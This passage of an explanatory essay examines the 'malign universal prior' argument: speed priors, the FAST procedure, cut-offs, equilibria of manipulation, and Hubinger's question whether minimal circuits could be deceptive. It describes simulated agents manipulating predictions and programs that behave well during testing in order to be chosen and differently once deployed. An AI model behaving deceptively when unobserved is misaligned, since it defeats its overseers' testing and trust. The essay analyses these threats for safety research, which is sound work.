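The host program has about $2^{4641}$ times the weight of the direct predictor. It would have to run for about $10^{1457}$ steps for the two weights to be equal. The running-time penalty puts the direct predictor ahead only if the host program is shorter by less than 159 bits, the difference between the two programs' penalties.

The example assumes that 200 bits cover everything the agents need, including the choice of this user. If they needed 6,000 bits, the direct predictor would outweigh them, but it would also outweigh them under M. So a penalty on running time is not enough by itself to exclude the agents. Whether they are excluded still depends on the same unknown lengths as before.

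The last row of the table corresponds to Schmidhuber's original prior. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, it gives each program a weight of $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$. A program that is one bit shorter can run four times as long for the same weight, compared with twice as long in the newer version. The original prior therefore favors short, slow programs more than the newer version does.

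Xu thinks a speed prior might reduce the agents' weight, because they must take control of their world, learn its physics and simulate other worlds before their host program predicts anything useful. He adds that a world with very fast agents might still dominate. The invented example shows that the agents need not be fast if the direct predictor is long enough.

Two of the theorems about speed priors seem to offer more protection than this. One limits the combined weight of programs that run for more than t steps to 1/t, so programs that run for more than $10^{60}$ steps have a combined weight of at most $10^{-60}$. But a user who conditions on a record compares only the programs that print it. The direct predictor's weight is about $10^{-1517}$, so slow programs can stay within the limit and still have nearly all of the weight among programs that print the record.

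The other theorem, by Filan and colleagues, concerns long records. If some program prints the first n bits within f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n), then the combined share of all programs slower than g(n) shrinks to zero as n increases. This could take a very long time. If the host program's running time grows with the square of the record's length and the direct predictor's grows only in proportion to it, the agents lose log₂ n bits of their lead, or about 40 bits by the trillionth observation. Losing 4,641 bits this way would take a record of about $10^{1397}$ bits. If both running times grow in proportion to the record's length, the theorem does not exclude the host program.

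The speed prior also limits a user's losses less tightly than M does. Under the speed prior, the total log loss is at most the length of the direct predictor plus the logarithm of its running time. The running time grows with the record, and each time it doubles, the limit rises by one bit. Filan and colleagues show that if a program can print the data in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the record's length), the number of errors grows at most logarithmically, whereas with M it would stay finite.

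### What a user of a speed prior could compute

Schmidhuber's prior comes with a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length l, for all l up to i, for $2^{i-l}$ steps. The host program in the example gets enough steps to print the record in phase 400, and the direct predictor in phase 5,040. By Filan and colleagues' formula, the first k phases take

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,2^{i} = 2^{k+1}(k-1) + 2 \text{ steps.}$$

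It takes about $10^{123}$ steps to reach the agents' host program and about $10^{1521}$ to reach the direct predictor. A user who stopped between those points would have found the host program but not the direct predictor.

No user in a world like ours would get that far. A computer that had performed $10^{18}$ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed 110 phases. Xu's lowest guess for a world with agents and an output channel was 80 bits. In phase 110, a program of that length runs for $2^{30}$ steps, or about a billion, which is only enough to update a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells a thousand times, so the cut-off would protect this user even though the penalty might not.

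Calculating a speed prior in practice requires a cut-off. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes running every program for every amount of time as "somewhat impractical" and uses a version with a fixed program length instead. Filan and colleagues prove that no program can approximate either speed prior to arbitrary relative accuracy in polynomial time. Their proof applies Putnam's procedure to the supposed fast approximation. A speed prior is therefore not the practical method that nostalgebraist had in mind.

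A speed prior is computable, so the agents could calculate it, but not in time to affect the phases they simulate. By the time a host program finishes simulating the first k phases, it has run for more than $2^k$ steps. FAST gives no program that many steps until after phase k, so the host program cannot then contribute to any of those phases. If the user stops after phase k, agents who wait for the user's answer therefore cannot influence it.

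Without a cut-off, the delay only increases the host program's running-time penalty. Simulating 400 phases would raise that penalty in the example from 199 bits to about 410, for a total of 610, still far below 5,040. An ideal speed prior thus replaces the absolute time limit with a penalty that the agents may be able to overcome.

### Fast programs that run slower ones

Users who insisted on the fastest program for a task might still end up with one that pursues its own goals. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) considers programs that perform well during testing in order to be chosen, then behave differently once they are in use. Unlike an honest program, such a program spends time checking whether the test is over. Christiano had left open whether the fastest program for a task could be deceptive in this way.

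Hubinger's answer depends on distinguishing the time it takes to find a program from the time the program takes to run. Suppose the task is to learn from a set of labelled pictures and then classify a new one. One method searches for $10^{12}$ steps and finds a rule that classifies the picture in $10^{6}$ steps. Another searches for only $10^{10}$ steps and finds a rule that takes $10^{9}$ steps. The second method is almost a hundred times faster overall, although its rule is a thousand times slower. Xu points out that such a rule could use the extra steps that classification doesn't need to pursue a goal.

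The formal argument uses minimal circuits, the smallest arrangements of logic gates that perform a task well enough. Hubinger assumes that, for some set of tasks, the minimal circuit searches for a policy and then runs it, and that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy. He then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by selecting one of them at random. The same circuit is minimal for the combined task, since the required average performance is the same. The combined task therefore has a minimal circuit that is sometimes deceptive.

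One commenter noticed that this proof doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. It also doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so any other property could take its place. Since a single task is also a set with one member, the claim about single tasks and the claim about sets are equivalent. The proof therefore shows that the two questions have the same answer, but not what that answer is. Hubinger replied that the assumption about search is meant to make it plausible that such a set of tasks exists.

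Another commenter doubted that the fastest program would search at all. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they cannot write down a direct solution, which would be faster if they could find it. In the extreme case, the solution could be a table listing the right answer to every question. Hubinger answered that a table grows with the number of tasks, and that its whole size counts toward the size of a circuit. For example, he would expect a method that moves downhill step by step to beat any table at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed about tables but still expected a collection of good built-in rules to be faster than learning, and the disagreement remained unsettled. A speed prior also counts length, so it would penalise a large table too.

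The argument does not extend to the slow civilisations in Christiano's scenario. An inner program's steps count toward the running time of the program that contains it, so a program that finishes in $10^{12}$ steps cannot contain a world that needs $10^{60}$. Hubinger's inner programs are slower than necessary, but still faster than the programs that contain them. They would have to acquire goals without billions of years of simulated evolution. A user with a strict time budget has more reason to worry about a compact program of this kind than about one of Christiano's civilisations. Hubinger concludes that favouring fast programs cannot be a complete solution, though it might be part of one.

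### Reasoning about programs without running them

Some approximations would not run programs. A user might instead estimate features of M by reasoning, which can quickly reach a conclusion about a very slow program. For example, it is immediately obvious that a program that counts to $10^{60}$ and then prints a 1 will eventually print a 1. A fast method can therefore give a slow program its full weight, so nostalgebraist's inference from "practical" to "prefers fast programs" fails in this case.

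A commenter on his post gave a reason why a careful reasoner might not penalise slow worlds. The physicist Max Tegmark has speculated that every computable world exists and that these worlds are distributed according to the universal prior. Someone who accepted this and wanted to know which world they were in would favour worlds with short programs, however long those programs took to run.

In such an approximation, the agents' weight depends on what the user infers about them. Suppose that a user thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that agents control nearly all the weight that fits the record and will print a 1. Otherwise, the user gives a 1 a probability of 0.1. The prediction is then

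$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28.$$

If a new argument persuaded the user that the chance was 90 per cent, the prediction would rise to 0.91. A user who had never heard of the agents would predict 0.1. The agents might behave identically in all three cases.

Nostalgebraist pointed out that this leaves the agents in any single world with little to gain. A user who reasons about what agents usually do doesn't examine particular worlds, so a world that departs from the pattern doesn't change the user's conclusion. Agents affect the conclusion only through their typical behavior, and only to the extent that the user understands that behavior correctly.

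It is unclear how much confidence such reasoning could deserve. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* could not imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any argument from metacosmology, the proposed statistical study of other worlds. The commenter was also confident that no such argument would persuade them to stab a family member. Kosoy asked them to imagine a study showing that simulators would send the whole family to heaven if the commenter did the stabbing and to hell if the commenter refused. She added that people already accept surgery and vaccination, which also look harmful.

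The commenter's doubts are reasonable as long as metacosmology has no results. But a remaining doubt of 5 per cent would protect very few users. In the calculation above, a user who was 95 per cent sure about the agents would still assign a probability of 0.955 to a 1.

A user is better protected if it can examine where a prediction comes from. Another participant in nostalgebraist's discussion thought the argument requires a user with a crude component that works out the most likely world and acts on the result without examining it. The component might predict that space will collapse within five minutes unless the user performs certain actions, which happen to rewrite the user's goals. A user who reasons about programs could notice that agents had an interest in this prediction and reject it, but the formula for M includes no such step.

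### Choosing the universal machine at random

Users of any approximation that depends on a universal machine could follow Xu's proposal and let precise historical details decide which machine they use. In the speed-prior example, the agents would lose 20 to 30 bits, which would raise the host program's total penalty from 399 to at most 429 bits. The direct predictor's total is 5,040 bits, so the precaution would change the outcome only if the two totals were much closer.

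It also adds little if there is already a fixed time budget, because agents who have to simulate the user's history to discover the machine will usually exceed that budget whether or not the machine depends on the history.

Xu points out that the value of randomising the choice of machine also depends on agents in different worlds being unable to coordinate. Suppose that each of a thousand possible machines favours a different world. If the agents in all these worlds agreed on a common aim, it would not matter which machine the user chose, because agents in the favoured world would act for the rest. Since they cannot communicate, each civilisation would have to work out which agreement the others would accept and trust them to keep it, which may be impossible.

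### Who would rely on such an approximation

Agents have no reason to spend resources on influencing an approximation that nobody uses. Xu suggests that human reasoning is evidence of how others will reason. If people conclude that the prior is unsafe and refuse to rely on it, civilisations elsewhere may do the same.

Nostalgebraist reached a different conclusion from a similar symmetry. If the users live in computable worlds, they and the agents are both inside programs, and both may want to know which program they are in. A civilisation that manipulates others spends effort on it and, if others reason as it does, is manipulated itself. All of them would be better off if none did it, and if they all recognise this, everyone can rely on the prior safely. The commenter he was discussing this with had expected nobody to use the prior unfiltered, but agreed that Nostalgebraist's alternative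 was possible.

The symmetry does not hold for users of the exact prior, because their world contains something that no program can compute, so they cannot manipulate M from inside a program. The agents could deceive these users without expecting them to do the same in return. Nostalgebraist described this as a contest between scheming, computable mortals and innocent, uncomputable angels, and thought the other problems he had raised applied to it too. The symmetry argument is therefore most relevant to computable approximations.

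Even there, it may fail because some users are naive. Xu gives the example of a world with so much computing power that as soon as someone discovered the prior, people could act on a close approximation of it, before anyone had thought about the danger. The commenter imagined worlds of powerful beings who had never learned to resist this kind of pressure, and thought many humans would also obey if they believed simulators were threatening them. But the agents would target only people who could affect events on a large scale and who were clever enough to think of the simulators but not clever enough to ignore the threat.

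At least three outcomes could therefore be stable:

| Outcome | What keeps it stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody relies on the prior or manipulates it | Agents would foresee that someone was about to rely on it and would target them |
| Everyone relies on the prior and nobody manipulates it | Each civilisation expects the others to make the same choice as itself |
| Naive users rely on the prior and agents manipulate them | The users have not considered the danger |

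If civilisations choose independently and cannot foresee each other's choices, neither of the first two outcomes is stable, because users would have reason to rely on a prior that nobody manipulates, and their reliance would give agents a reason to manipulate it. Suppose that a user gains 1 by relying on an honest prior and loses 20 by relying on a manipulated one, and that each attempt at manipulation uses resources worth 1 to the agents and gains them 100 if the user relies on the prior. The only equilibrium is then mixed. Users rely on the prior 1 per cent of the time, so the agents' average gain from an attempt equals the resources it uses. Agents make an attempt about 5 per cent of the time, so users gain nothing on average by relying on the prior. With these invented numbers, the risk of manipulation makes the prior almost useless even though manipulation is rare.

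A sceptic in the same discussion thought that the agents would not try to influence predictions, because they would know that a predictor that reasoned well would refuse to respond. A user could adopt that policy, but M cannot include it because M is a fixed sum over programs. The argument therefore works only for users who do more than act on M's output.

The symmetry also assumes that everyone has similar influence. If one civilisation's program is 300 bits shorter than another's on the machines that both use, the second can do almost nothing in return, so the first has little reason to hold back.

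### Views on real AI systems

The participants disagree about whether the danger matters outside theory. Xu wrote that it might not, because the universal prior is so difficult to compute. But he noted that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, whose training implicitly favours some explanations over others.

Christiano commented under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the effect is "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". He thought the problem arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, a situation designers should avoid for other reasons. In his view, removing the agents' programs would not fix this, because it would make the predictor even weaker.

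Kosoy thinks the danger could extend beyond the universal prior to powerful AI systems based on speed priors or neural networks. She considers it unsafe to rely on an AI being too weak to work out metacosmology, because that protection would disappear as the AI improved. She proposes changing the form of the hypotheses so that they describe the world without a separate rule for locating the AI's observations in it. She expects the simulated agents' hypotheses to remain after this change but to lose most of their advantage in length.

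In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) likewise holds that the part about Solomonoff's method is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument can replace it. If he is right, the uncomputability of M would not be enough to refute the concern, because the general argument could apply to someone who never tries to approximate M. But theorems about M would no longer support the argument, so its proponents would need another way to show that the agents' predictions deserve weight.

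A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* expects the scenario to fail at some obstacle when someone tries to formalise it. The commenter who described the crude component for locating oneself among possible worlds thinks the argument is irrelevant to real life, because current AI development does not seem to be heading toward systems with such a component. A system trained from a language model could probably recognise and reject suspicious hypotheses, as people can.

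The defender of Christiano's argument replied that the argument illustrates an extreme form of a common problem, in which a poorly chosen prior has unexpected effects. For example, a game-playing program might look ahead and use a learned estimate of how good each position is. If that estimate overvalued something that is usually only a means to winning, the program would pursue it as if it were the goal, even though the designers had specified the goal correctly. The defender agreed that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing power would not be at risk from programs inside it, since none could predict better. But the algorithms people build are usually not optimal, so they may find more efficient ones internally, and those may have goals of their own.
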